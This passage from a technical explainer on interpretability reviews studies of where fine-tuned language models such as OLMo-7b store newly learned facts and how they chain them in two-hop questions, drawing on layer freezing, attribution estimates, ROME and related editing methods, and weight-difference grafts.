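| w₁ from 0.1 to 1, w₂ = 1 | 0.1 to 1 | informative 0.9 | downstream 0.9 |
| w₁ = 1, w₂ from 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 1 | upstream 0.9 | informative 0.9 |
| both from 0.1 to 1 | 0.01 to 1 | informative 0.09, upstream 0.09 | informative 0.09, downstream 0.09 |

In the last row the output rises by 0.99, but either new weight alone raises it only from 0.01 to 0.1. The two informative scores add up to 0.18. The remaining 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9) appears only when both weights change, so no single component's score includes it.

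An informative score measures what a new weight does inside an otherwise old model, so a component scores well only if the old components can use its output. If fine-tuning stored John Doe's address in an unusual form and also changed a later component to read that form, both changes would score low. The method is therefore better at finding new facts that the old components can read than at finding those that only a changed component can read.

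For the second hop, this may not be a serious problem. The sentence "John Doe lives in Tokyo" doesn't mention a language, so training on it doesn't directly favor changes to the components that link Tokyo to Japanese. The interaction is more likely within the first hop, where a change in one early layer might help a change in the next layer retrieve Tokyo. Redundancy would cause the opposite error. If two blocks each fully learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo, either could make "Japanese" likely without the other, and their scores would add up to more than the actual gain. Comparing the sum of all informative scores with the total rise in reward would reveal a large imbalance in either direction, unless the two errors cancelled out.

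### Estimating a thousand effects at once

Feng and colleagues computed their scores for OLMo-7b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and one MLP block, which makes 1,056 components. Computing exact informative scores requires running the model separately for each component on every question.

To save time, they used a straight-line approximation. A backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the slope of the reward with respect to every weight and every activation at once. Multiplying a slope by the size of a change gives an estimate of that change's effect:

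R[v ← v₁] − R[v ← v₂] ≈ (∂R/∂v) · (v₁ − v₂)

The informative and downstream scores then become

informative(C) ≈ ∂R/∂W_C · (W′_C − W_C)

downstream(C) ≈ ∂R/∂y_C · (f_C(z′_C, W_C) − y_C)

Computing the informative scores of all components on a question takes one forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) and one backward pass. The downstream scores take about three forward passes and one backward pass.

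The upstream score is harder, because "all later layers" means a different set of layers for components at different depths, and each set needs its own mixture of old and new weights. Feng and colleagues used a substitute that takes the slope from the complete fine-tuned model:

upstream*(C) = (∂R/∂y_C in the fine-tuned model − ∂R/∂y_C in the base model) · (y_C − ȳ_C)

For small weight changes, the sum of this substitute and the other two estimates equals the change in the component's estimated importance. The three scores are therefore on the same scale, so their sizes can be meaningfully compared.

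However, changes in *earlier* layers also affect the substitute. Suppose a component outputs 1, a later layer multiplies that output by a signal from an earlier layer, and fine-tuning raises the signal from 0.1 to 1. The slope for the component then rises by 0.9. If the component's average output is 0, its substitute score is 0.9, but its true upstream score is 0 because no later weight has changed.

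In the toy chain, the straight-line estimates are exact because the output is proportional to each weight. In a real network, they can be far off. Attribution patching uses the same approximation to estimate the results of activation patching. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared these estimates with the actual effects for the connections between components and found a fairly weak match (R² = 0.27), with the estimates about double the actual effects overall. For one badly overestimated connection, the researchers moved the activation gradually from its old value to its new one. The effect grew quickly at first and then levelled off, so the slope at the start exaggerated the total.

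Estimates can also be too small, and *AtP* (2024) describes two reasons why the method misses components that matter. One is attention saturation. If a head attends to two tokens and the first token's score is 10 points higher, that token gets 99.995% of the attention, and small changes in the scores have almost no effect. If a change then moves the scores by 20 points in favour of the second token, an estimate based on the slope gives a shift in attention of about 0.1 percentage points, but nearly all of the attention moves.

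The other reason is cancellation. A component can affect the answer both directly and through later components, and when the two effects have opposite signs, a small error in estimating one can bring the estimated total close to zero. In two of the worst misses, the direct effect was about 5 and 12 times the total. *AtP* proposes a correction for each problem, but Feng and colleagues' formulas use the plain slope.

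The effects of weight changes may be easier to estimate than those of activation changes. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), most of the error in the straight-line estimate comes from the quadratic term, which grows with the square of the change. Halving a change therefore halves the estimate but cuts this error to a quarter, and the weight changes here were tiny. Feng and colleagues trained on 20 facts in batches of eight for eight passes, or at most 24 updates. Their optimiser, Adam, typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate (0.000003) per update, so a typical weight can't have moved by much more than 0.00007. But together these tiny changes were enough to turn a model that was guessing into one that ranked the right language first. Correcting for the curvature of one component's effect also wouldn't recover the missing 0.81 in the toy chain, because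 that comes from two components changing together.

### Forty invented facts

Feng and colleagues named their two datasets, First-hop and Second-hop, after the hop that the new fact supplies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the people's names, such as Grace Miller and Ethan Parker, and the cities, such as Paris, Tokyo, Addis Ababa and Nairobi.

| Dataset | Training sentence | Test prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
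| First-hop | [Name] lives in [city] | The people in the city [name] is from speak | the city's language |
| Second-hop | The mayor of [city] is [name] | The mayor of the city that contains [landmark] is | the mayor's name |

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the model separately on each dataset. They counted only errors on the last part of each training sentence, the city or the mayor's name. They also froze the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and final vectors into predictions, so training could change only the layers in between.

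Feng and colleagues started from the last OLMo-7b checkpoint before the final phase of pretraining, in which developers usually lower the learning rate to zero. They chose this checkpoint so that the new facts would resemble facts that appear in the middle of pretraining. After fine-tuning, the correct language had a mean rank of 0.00 among the twenty options, meaning the model ranked it first for every person. The correct mayor had a mean rank of 1.80. Both had been at chance level before fine-tuning.

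### Where the scores peak

Heads and MLP blocks produce an output at every token position, so each score splits into one part per position. Feng and colleagues averaged these parts over each dataset and plotted them by layer and prompt word. For attention, they summed the scores of all heads in each layer.

On the First-hop data, the informative scores of the MLP blocks peak at the person's name, in the first 24 of the 32 layers. The downstream scores peak at the last token of the prompt, "speak". This matches the first row of the toy chain, where a changed component comes early and an unchanged one later uses its result. The downstream score uses each component's old weights, so it is fairly direct evidence that the base model's components can turn John Doe's new address into a language, though it doesn't rule out a loose association with Japan.

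On the Second-hop data, the informative scores of the MLP blocks peak at the last token, "is". These blocks are in the "early-middle" layers according to the caption of the maps in the published study, but in the last eight according to its main text. The main text is probably right, because undoing the changes in the last eight layers damages answers about mayors, while undoing those in the first 24 hardly does.

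This late peak may exaggerate how much the late layers store about particular cities. The mayors' names are the answers in both the training sentences and the test. If fine-tuning simply made all twenty names more likely after "The mayor of", the log probability of the right name would rise even if the model had learned nothing about who governs Tokyo. Such a general boost could easily happen in the late layers at the last token. The test with undone changes avoids this problem by comparing the right name with the other nineteen, so the late layers must hold at least some links between individual cities and mayors. The concern is smaller for the First-hop data, since the training sentences contain no languages.

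In earlier accounts of how models store facts, the model recalls a fact at the last token of a name, but in these maps both "John" and "Doe" had high informative scores. The dataset might explain this. All twenty first names are different, so "Grace" alone identifies Grace Miller. If there were several people called Grace, the model would also need the surname.

In both datasets, the late attention heads at the last token had noticeable informative scores. Feng and colleagues conclude that these heads store some factual information, contrary to the rule of thumb that heads only move it. But a head's weights determine both which tokens it attends to and what it copies from them, and the informative score combines the two. A late head could score well because fine-tuning made it attend more to "John Doe", where an MLP block had already retrieved Tokyo. To find out, one would have to score the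 matrices inside the head separately.

### How closely do new and old facts match?

The maps help answer the question about old and new facts only when compared across the two datasets. Each hop is new in one dataset and old in the other, so it can be located in two ways.

| | Score that locates the new fact | Score that locates the old fact |
|---|---|---|
| First hop | informative, First-hop data | upstream, Second-hop data |
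| Second hop | informative, Second-hop data | downstream, First-hop data |

If the two scores in the same row peak in the same place, new facts are being stored roughly where the model handles old ones. Feng and colleagues report that the peaks match for both hops. For the first hop, both scores peak in the early and middle MLP blocks at the starting entity, whether a person or a landmark. For the second hop, both peak in MLP blocks at the last token. Feng and colleagues say this pattern agrees with what Yang and colleagues and Biran and colleagues found for facts that models already knew.

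The evidence for the first hop is weaker than this suggests, because descriptions of the upstream scores conflict. In *How do language models generalize to implications of facts*, an earlier draft of the study, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt write that the upstream scores on the Second-hop data are mostly in the late layers at the last token, just before the informative components. In the next paragraph, they place the same scores in the early and middle layers at the landmark. The version published at ICML in 2025 keeps only the second description. Both descriptions could be partly true. A head that brings Tokyo to the end of the sentence is upstream of the new fact about its mayor, because the changed block needs what the head delivers, but the model works out elsewhere that Senso-ji is in Tokyo. So a high upstream score doesn't necessarily show where the old first hop happens.

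Even if the maps match exactly as described, they match only by layer range and token position. The first 24 layers make up three-quarters of the model, so two components picked at random would both fall in that range 56% of the time. The token positions make the match more specific, but the prompt largely determines them, because a fact about John Doe can't affect the model's output before his name appears, and the model has to produce the answer at the last token.

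The order of the layers similarly limits where the first hop can happen, because it has to leave enough layers for the second. The maps rule out a model that keeps usable first-hop facts only in its last few layers, but they can't distinguish shared components from separate ones in the same part of the model. They would still show a peak in the early layers at his name if fine-tuning had stored his address in early MLP blocks that play no part in finding the cities of famous people.

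A component-by-component comparison would take both scores from one row of the table for each of the 1,056 components and calculate how well one predicts the other. The published maps don't allow this for attention, because they add up the heads in each layer. Feng and colleagues made such a comparison in a different experiment, after teaching the model an invented rule that links cities to animals. They computed an informative score and a downstream score, which should both have picked out the components that apply the new rule. The correlation was statistically significant but small, with one score accounting for 10% of the variation in the other for MLP blocks (r² = 0.10) and 7% for attention heads (r² = 0.07). With scores this noisy, a weak correlation between old and new facts would be hard to interpret, and the matching maps could hide large differences between individual components.

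The agreement with earlier studies is also loose, because those studies examined other models and used "late" to mean different layers. In Biran and colleagues' models with around 32 layers, the answer first appeared at the last token around layer 13 to 17, on average. If OLMo-7b is similar, its last eight layers come well after a typical old second hop first produces its answer. New facts about mayors might then reach the output through a later route than old facts do, or the old route might continue into the late layers after the answer first becomes readable.

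*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) gives some support to the second possibility. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the second hop draws on the bridge entity from the middle layers to about layer 24. The study also suggests that 24 layers is too generous a range for the first hop. Inserting the bridge entity into the model's running vector in layers 2 to 10 helped with the second hop, but inserting it in the late layers did not. In Qwen3-8B the useful range was layers 6 to 12. Scaled to the 32 layers of OLMo-7b, the range in Qwen2.5-7B would end at around layer 11. An address stored in layer 20 would therefore count as "early-middle" in Feng and colleagues' terms but might still arrive too late to be much use.

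### Learning rates and other models

Feng and colleagues repeated the training at four learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.00003, with 4, 8, 12 or 16 passes over the facts and five random seeds for each combination. The model's ability to chain the new facts depended heavily on the learning rate. The model seemed to learn the training facts equally well at 0.000003, the rate they used for the maps, and at 0.00001, but it did significantly worse on the two-hop queries at the higher rate.

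If an address is usable because it is stored in the early layers, the model trained at the higher rate should have weaker informative scores at the names in those layers. The published maps cover only the lower rate, where chaining worked well, so they can't show whether the scores would have predicted the failure at the higher rate. Comparing maps for both rates would be a good test of the whole framework and would need no new data.

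Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B went through the same training runs. Each could chain new first-hop facts at some learning rate, though the best rate differed between models. They did worse on the Second-hop data, but the mean rank of the correct mayor still fell significantly with every seed. The effects were weaker than in OLMo-7b and more sensitive to the training settings, and Feng and colleagues leave the reason open. One difference is that the OLMo checkpoint came from before the final phase of pretraining, while the other three were finished models.

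The paper measured only how well these three models answered and did not map their component scores. So the finding that new first-hop facts go into the early and middle layers and new second-hop facts into the late layers comes from one checkpoint of one model, trained on forty invented facts at one learning rate.

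## Limiting which layers may change

The component maps lead to an easily tested prediction. If OLMo-7b keeps a usable address for John Doe in its first 24 layers, it should stop inferring "Japanese" when those layers have their base weights, but keep inferring it when only the last eight layers do. It should still give the name of Tokyo's new mayor in the first case, but not in the second.

Feng and colleagues tested this in two ways. In one, they fine-tuned every layer and then restored one of the two groups to its base weights, which undid whatever that group had learned. In the other, they froze one group at its base weights before training, so only the other group could learn the facts.

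Restoring weights after fine-tuning and freezing them beforehand both produce a model with some original layers and some fine-tuned ones. Restoring shows where ordinary fine-tuning put the facts, while freezing shows where training can put them when only certain layers may change. Restoring can also make a layer look less useful than it was. If layer 28 learned to use a signal that layer 12 began producing only during fine-tuning, resetting layer 12 removes that signal. Freezing avoids this problem because the trainable layers are tested alongside the same frozen layers they were trained with.

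The table gives the mean rank of the correct answer among the twenty options (guessing averages 9.5).

| Layers with base weights | New first hop: the fact itself | New first hop: two-hop query | New second hop: the fact itself | New second hop: two-hop query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24, restored afterwards | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Last 8, restored afterwards | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |
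| First 24, frozen beforehand | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8, frozen beforehand | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| All 32 (the base model) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

All eight two-hop results from the partly restored or frozen models match the prediction. They come from running the altered models rather than from straight-line estimates, so they are stronger evidence than the maps. But they use the same checkpoint and forty facts, and Feng and colleagues report only one way of dividing the layers. Every figure is a multiple of 0.05, as a single run on twenty questions would produce, so the table probably doesn't average over several training runs.

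Some ability to chain facts seems to remain even in the last eight layers. With twenty questions, a model that ranked the options at random would get a mean rank between about 8.2 and 10.8 two-thirds of the time, so a mean rank of 6.50 is probably not luck. These layers may have just enough depth for a little chaining, or they may have learned a loose association between John Doe and Japan.

The restored models also show that ordinary fine-tuning spreads each fact over many layers. Without the changes in the first 24 layers, the model's recall of addresses fell about halfway to the level of guessing, but its recall of mayors fell much less. Without the changes in the last eight, it still recalled nearly everything. Feng and colleagues conclude that the facts are spread across all layers but disproportionately in the early and middle ones. However, the first 24 layers are three-quarters of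 the total, so we would expect some imbalance even if the facts were spread evenly.

### Why freezing the early layers helped

Freezing the first 24 layers left the model fewer places to store the facts about the new mayors, but it used those facts better than it did after full fine-tuning, with a mean rank of 0.50 instead of 1.80.

Restoring the early layers after training did not improve the mean rank, which was 1.85. This suggests that the problem isn't damage to old knowledge that the question needs, such as the fact that Senso-ji is in Tokyo, because restoring those layers should have repaired it. The result isn't conclusive, since a mismatch between the restored layers and the trained ones could have cancelled out the benefit.

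A more likely explanation is that the early layers learned the facts first and left the late layers little to learn. Training adjusts weights only while the model still makes errors on the training sentences. Once changes in the early layers have made "John Doe" the likely continuation of "The mayor of Tokyo is", little error remains to make the late layers learn his name, even though the question about Senso-ji needs it there. The recall figures fit this explanation. After full fine-tuning, the changes in the late layers alone gave a mean rank of 0.95 for the mayors, but when only the late layers were trained, they reached 0.00.

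Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, describe a similar effect. They trained models on invented countries, their capitals and the animals those capitals are famous for, then asked questions in which both hops were new, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for. Training on plain statements of the facts seemed to teach the models mainly which words go together. Afterward, the name of Andoria's capital was about as likely to follow "The capital city of Andoria is not" as "The capital city of Andoria is". Zhang, Li and Wu argue that this shallow learning is enough to minimize the training error, which then prevents the models from learning the fact in a more usable form.

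Their remedy is to train the model, reset the upper two-thirds of its layers to their base weights, and train the whole model again on the same text. In Llama 3 8B, this raised accuracy on the two-hop questions from 38.8% to 51.2%. Training only the lower third from the start barely helped (40.5%). They suggest that the lower layers, when trained alone, learn the word associations themselves.

Both studies suggest that learning a fact in one part of a model can prevent training from storing it in another, but they disagree on which part matters. Zhang, Li and Wu also restored base weights layer by layer, both up from the first layer and down from the last. They report that reasoning with new facts always depends mainly on changes in the lowest third of the model, including for two-hop questions. The second hop in these questions was also new, so Feng and colleagues' results suggest that the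 late layers should matter too. The studies used different models and training texts, and Zhang, Li and Wu put five worked examples in each prompt, so it's hard to say why the results disagree.

The improvement from 1.80 to 0.50 may also be partly due to chance. The twenty ranks sum to 36 in the first case and 10 in the second, so two mayors moving from rank 13 to rank 0 would account for the whole difference.

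Transformers that had already learned to chain invented facts also had more trouble using new facts as the second hop. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that these models could use newly learned facts as the first hop immediately, but when the new fact was the second hop, they often found the bridge entity and still failed to give the answer.

### Why recall tests miss the difference

When asked directly for each city's new mayor, OLMo-7b answers perfectly whether its early or late layers were frozen during fine-tuning, with a mean rank of 0.00 in both cases. But when the question names a landmark instead of the city, the model with frozen early layers ranks the right mayor at or near the top, while the one with frozen late layers does only moderately better than guessing.

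The direct question names Tokyo, so a link from Tokyo to its mayor can work in almost any layer. To answer the question about Senso-ji, however, the model needs that link in a late layer. Recall therefore shows that the model has stored the fact, but not whether the fact is in a layer where the model can combine it with another.

### ROME and the choice of layer

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues proposed finding where a model stores a fact and editing it there. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. This method adds random noise to the subject's name in one run, then tests which activations from a normal run restore the right answer. In an example about the Space Needle, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. On average, activations from early-to-middle MLP blocks at the last token of the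 name produced the strongest recovery.

Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), changes one matrix in one of these blocks. It treats the matrix W as a lookup table. Let k be the vector that enters the matrix when the model reads "Tokyo", and v the output that would make the model name the new mayor. Leaving out an adjustment that helps to protect other facts, the edit is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

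Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v, and an input at right angles to k gives the same output as before.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing really shows where to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J already knew, traced each one, and replaced it with a false one at nine different layers. They measured success mainly by the rewrite score,

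rewrite = (p′ − p) / (1 − p)

where p is the probability of the new answer before the edit and p′ its probability afterwards. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in this score. Adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits were even slightly less successful for facts with a strong trace there (a correlation of −0.13).

The first of these results is less dramatic than it sounds, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods, other measures of success, and tasks that erased or strengthened a fact instead of replacing it. Across the methods and tasks they compared, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store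 a fact, though only some happen to, and that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute.

Feng and colleagues' frozen models support that idea for recall, since either group of layers could learn all the facts. But Hase and colleagues tested edits only on the original sentence, on paraphrases of it and on similar subjects that should stay the same, and none of these tests requires chaining. Feng and colleagues reply that location matters because it determines how the model can use the fact, and they recommend editing facts "at every point" in the model. The two findings are compatible because many layers can hold a new fact that the model only has to repeat, but far fewer can hold one that it has to use as a particular hop.

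### Editing the deeper layers too

Two benchmarks, RippleEdits (by Cohen and colleagues) and MQuAKE (Multi-hop Question Answering for Knowledge Editing), test whether edited models can chain facts. MQuAKE's questions take two to four hops, and the version that editing researchers often use has 3,000 invented changes to facts.

*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how an edit fails. After an edit that makes Hartford the capital of Spain, the model answers "Hartford" when asked directly for Spain's capital. But it still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Pablo Picasso's country of citizenship.

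To find out why, they examined GPT-J with the logit lens. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity was most visible at the last token around layers 15 to 17, and the answer around layers 21 to 24. Suppressing the bridge entity in the running vector at layers 17 to 19 made the final answer less likely. An edit at layer 6 comes too early to help here, because the model hasn't yet computed that the question is about Spain.

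They also suppressed the bridge entity in the output of individual MLP blocks and found an effect in layers 17 to 21, which they take as evidence that these blocks look up the second fact. This evidence is weaker because they read the answer's probability from the same altered output. If the model represents "Spain" and "Madrid" in similar ways, suppressing one would weaken the other even if the block hadn't looked anything up.

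Their solution, IFMET, edits both shallow and deep MLP layers, using a two-hop prompt for the deep ones. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) comes closer to Feng and colleagues' advice. It proposes applying ROME separately to several layers between the 5th and the 20th and combining the edited layers in one model, so that the new fact is available at whichever of those layers a multi-hop chain needs it. Each edit is strong enough to change the answer by itself, so several together could overshoot.

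### Editing only the circuit

The methods described so far choose whole layers or MLP blocks. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) choose individual connections between components and freeze every weight matrix outside the resulting circuit.

To find the circuit, the paper compares two prompts that differ only in the starting entity, which is Fernando Santos in one and Lionel Messi in the other. Both prompts call for the head of state of the country where that person is a citizen. The paper scores each connection with a version of attribution patching that averages the slope over five points along the path from one prompt to the other, which reduces the error of the straight-line estimate.

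They mapped 100 two-hop questions in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers numbered from 0. The important components formed three clusters:

- MLP blocks in layers 0 to 10, which probably retrieve the first fact
- MLP blocks in layers 17 to 22, which may help to combine the facts
- attention heads and MLP blocks in layers 29 to 35

For one question, the two-hop circuit included components that were absent from the circuit for the second hop alone. These components were mostly in the middle and late layers, so an edit guided only by the second-hop question would have missed them.

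Zhao and colleagues then restored attention heads one at a time to see which ones helped recover the bridge entity or the final answer. Of the 54 heads with a noticeable effect, 14 mainly affected the bridge entity, 9 mainly affected the answer, and 31 affected both. The median layer was 23 for the first group and 31 for the second. But they measured the effect on the bridge entity by asking for it directly, so these heads may not help the model find it when answering a two-hop question.

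Their editing method, MCircKE, keeps the few thousand most important connections and applies LoRA only to the matrices they involve. It outperforms other methods on MQuAKE even when trained on only the edited fact. The table gives accuracy on multi-hop questions, with accuracy on the edited fact in brackets. CaKE, an earlier method, also trains on multi-hop sentences generated from the edit.

| Model | LoRA without a circuit | ROME | CaKE | MCircKE |
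|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 24% (49%) | 15% (53%) | 35% (72%) | 50% (65%) |
| GPT-2 XL | 26% (53%) | 13% (62%) | 41% (77%) | 49% (74%) |
| GPT-J | 10% (48%) | 23% (52%) | 56% (85%) | 59% (85%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% (36%) | 39% (86%) | 35% (85%) | 46% (88%) |

On GPT-2 Large, MCircKE was worse than CaKE at recalling the edited fact but much better at using it. In a separate comparison on 1,000 edits to the same model, training only the circuit gave 68% on multi-hop questions, compared with 39% for training everything, 26% for training only the MLP blocks, and 15% for training an equal number of random connections. Like freezing layers in Feng and colleagues' work, limiting training to the circuit helped the model chain new facts. But Zhao and colleagues forced the changes into the circuit, so their results show that the components a model already uses for chaining are a good place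 to put a new fact, not that ordinary fine-tuning would put it there.

MCircKE also has an advantage over ordinary fine-tuning because it uses advance information about how the model will need to use the edit. Zhao and colleagues find the circuit with a multi-hop prompt built from the chain of facts that MQuAKE supplies. Someone who teaches a model that John Doe is mayor of Tokyo usually doesn't know which questions will follow.

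The accuracy figures may also overstate how much chaining occurs. Zhao and colleagues test one edit at a time, and when the edited fact is the last hop, the correct answer is the word the model has just learned. A model that answered "Hartford" to any question about a capital would get the Picasso question right. On MQuAKE-T, a version of the benchmark with real changes to facts, GPT-2 Large edited with MCircKE reached 98.9% on multi-hop questions. Zhang, Li and Wu used a model about 90 times larger, and their best result on that dataset was 85.7%, although they trained and tested it differently.

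Zhao and colleagues checked for side effects on two general knowledge and reasoning tests, where scores changed by less than half a percentage point. Those tests might not reveal this problem. A better check would be to ask the model for the capital of Claude Monet's country of citizenship, which should still be Paris.

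## Transplanting weight changes

Restoring a layer's base weights shows whether the model depends on the changes training made to that layer, but not what the layer learned. Training might have stored John Doe's city there, or it might have improved the model's ability to infer a language from a city. Either would appear as small changes to the same kinds of matrices.

One way to test what a weight difference contains is to move it into a model that has learned different facts. If the difference contains only memorised answers, the second model will repeat them. If it contains a way of getting from a city to an answer, the second model should be able to use it for people whose cities it learned by itself.

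### Masks and weight arithmetic

A graft takes some weights from the fine-tuned model and the rest from the base model. If θ stands for the full list of a model's weights, then

θ_graft = θ_base + γ ∘ (θ_fine-tuned − θ_base)

The mask γ is a list with a zero or one for each weight, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The model uses the fine-tuned weight where γ is 1 and the base weight where γ is 0. The partly restored models that Feng and colleagues tested are grafts of this kind, with γ set to 0 in either the first 24 layers or the last eight.

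*Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues, 2023) used an optimisation procedure to find a mask with very few ones. The weights it selected, about 0.01% of the total, accounted for more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance on its task. The procedure looks for a small set of weights that is enough, and other sets might have done just as well, so the result doesn't show that the skill was only in those weights. Panigrahi and colleagues studied skills that apply to a whole task, which may be stored differently in a model's weights from single facts.

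In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Kholmovaia, Youssef and colleagues trained a single mask to undo many different factual edits made with ROME and a related method, MEMIT. The mask reversed 80% of the edits used in training and over 70% of edits not used in training. To work on the latter, it must affect something that edits to different facts have in common. So the weight difference after learning a single fact may include changes that aren't specific to that fact, and comparing the model before and after would pick up these along with the specific ones. Ordinary fine-tuning may differ from these methods, which always change the same few matrices.

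Researchers can also do arithmetic with whole weight differences. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco and colleagues treated each difference as a vector that can be added or subtracted. One of their combinations works like an analogy. If model A relates to model B as model C relates to an unknown model D, then C + (B − A) is a guess at D's weights. Feng and colleagues used the same formula to separate new facts from the mechanisms that draw conclusions from them.

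### An invented relation

Feng and colleagues wanted to know how a model develops parts that can turn a stored fact into a conclusion. Rerunning the pretraining of OLMo-7b with its documents in a different order would have been very expensive, so they took the same checkpoint as before, taught it a new kind of conclusion, and treated this as a small imitation of pretraining.

They assigned a random animal to each of their twenty cities and invented two verbs, so that if Tokyo's animal is the tiger, "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They first trained the model on both the city and the animal for 80 of 100 invented people. They then trained it on only the cities for the other 20 and tested whether it could name their animals. As before, the measure is the mean rank of the right answer among twenty options, where guessing averages 9.5.

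No training sentence links a city to an animal, so the model has to use the people linked to both Tokyo and the tiger, on average four per city, to infer that the two are paired. In the John Doe example, by contrast, the base model's training data could have included many statements that people in Tokyo speak Japanese.

The hypothesis behind the experiment is that training on an implication can teach a model to derive it only if the model already knows the underlying fact. Suppose the weights already contain "Grace Miller dax Tokyo", and the next training sentence is "Grace Miller wug the tiger". Training can reduce the error on this sentence in two ways. It can store the tiger as a separate fact about Grace Miller, or it can strengthen a path that retrieves Tokyo from the weights and turns it into "tiger". The second way also helps the model predict "tiger" for everyone else in Tokyo, including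 people who haven't appeared in training yet. If the sentence about the tiger comes first, the weights contain no city for Grace Miller, so the model can only memorise the tiger as a separate fact.

### Facts before implications

This hypothesis predicts that the order of the training data matters. Feng and colleagues trained three copies of the model on the same sentences, each appearing eight times. One copy received all the cities before all the animals, one received all the animals first, and one received everything shuffled.

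All three copies learned the cities and animals of the 80 people in the first round. But after the second round, the copy that had seen the animals first was significantly worse than the other two at naming the new people's animals. It had learned the same sentences as the others but was less able to use a new city.

The shuffled copy also did well, though its training didn't end on animals. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the copy trained on cities first did well because it had practised the animal sentences most recently. By the end of the first shuffled pass, the model has seen every city at least once, so in the remaining seven passes every animal sentence comes after the fact that implies it. Ordinary pretraining is probably most like this case, because texts mention well-known facts repeatedly.

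Even in the copy that saw animals first, the mean rank of the right animal improved somewhat as the model learned the new people's cities. Feng and colleagues attribute this to another mechanism that they haven't identified. Perhaps the model used the animals to learn the cities. Once it associates Grace Miller with the tiger, it can predict her city more easily by linking the tiger to Tokyo. The test requires the opposite link, from Tokyo to the tiger, but learning the first link might bring the model's representations of the two closer together. Learning that a new person's city is Tokyo would then make "tiger" slightly more likely too.

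The unexplained part was larger in some other models. In Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B, training on cities first worked better than the reverse order in some settings and about as well in others. In some runs, both orders clearly improved results by about the same amount. The order of facts and implications therefore affects whether a model can combine a new fact with an old one, but training on the facts first doesn't seem strictly necessary.

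### Moving the machinery to other facts

If the hypothesis is right, the cities-first copy stored facts in the first half of its training and built the path from cities to animals in the second. The weight change during the second half should contain that path, which should also work in another model.

To test this, Feng and colleagues made a second version of the data in which the same 80 people had different cities. They call these facts counterfactual. In the original version, say, Grace Miller goes with Tokyo and so with the tiger. In the reshuffled version she goes with Cairo, whose animal is the zebra. The experiment had five steps:

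1. Train the base model on the original cities, which gives the weights W_F.
2. Train that model further on the original animals, which gives W_F,Impl.
3. Subtract to get the change from the second step, W_F,Impl − W_F.
4. Train a fresh copy of the base model on the reshuffled cities only, which gives W_F′.
5. Add the change from step 3 to the model from step 4.

The result is

W_graft = W_F′ + W_F,Impl − W_F

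For comparison, they made a control graft by training the base model (W) directly on the original animals, without teaching it any cities first, and adding that change to the same model:

W_control = W_F′ + W_Impl − W

| Model | Animals that follow from the reshuffled cities | Original animals | Reshuffled cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the reshuffled cities only | 9.13 | 8.55 | 0.00 |
| With the graft | 1.13 | 3.30 | 0.10 |
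| With the control graft | 8.38 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

With the graft, the model ranked the zebra near the top for Grace Miller, although no copy of the model had trained on a sentence that linked her to a zebra. The model from step 4 had learned to link her to Cairo but had learned nothing about animals. The transplanted change came from a model that had learned about animals but linked her to Tokyo. To get "zebra", the grafted model had to combine the city from the step 4 model with the step from city to animal in the transplanted change.

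The control learned the same 80 animal sentences, but its transplanted weight change carried over mostly memorised answers. With this change, the host model ranked the tiger near the top for Grace Miller but the zebra close to chance. A bad fit between the transplanted weights and the host model can't explain this, because the host repeated the transplanted answers almost perfectly and still recalled the reshuffled cities.

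The graft also carried over some of the original answers, which had a mean rank of 3.30. This carryover is larger than it may seem, because when a person's animal differs between the two versions, only one of the two answers can have rank 0. A model that always put the zebra first could give the tiger a rank of 1 at best. Feng and colleagues conclude that training on the animals partly builds the path from cities to animals and partly leads the model to memorise the answers.

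The mix of the two depends on the learning rate. The table shows averages over five runs in which the models saw each sentence four times rather than eight.

| Learning rate | Graft: reshuffled animals | Graft: original animals | Control graft: reshuffled animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 6.2 | 0.97 | 8.7 |
| 0.000003 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| 0.00001 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 9.0 |
| 0.00003 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 9.6 |

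At the lowest rate, the graft behaves much more like the control and mostly transfers memorised answers. At the highest rate, it barely works, and the model doesn't even recall its reshuffled cities well (a mean rank of 4.8). With the main experiment's settings, the averages over five runs were 1.7 for the reshuffled animals and 3.4 for the original ones, compared with 8.9 for the reshuffled animals in the control. So the 1.13 in the first table is slightly better than typical, but the difference from the control is not due to luck.

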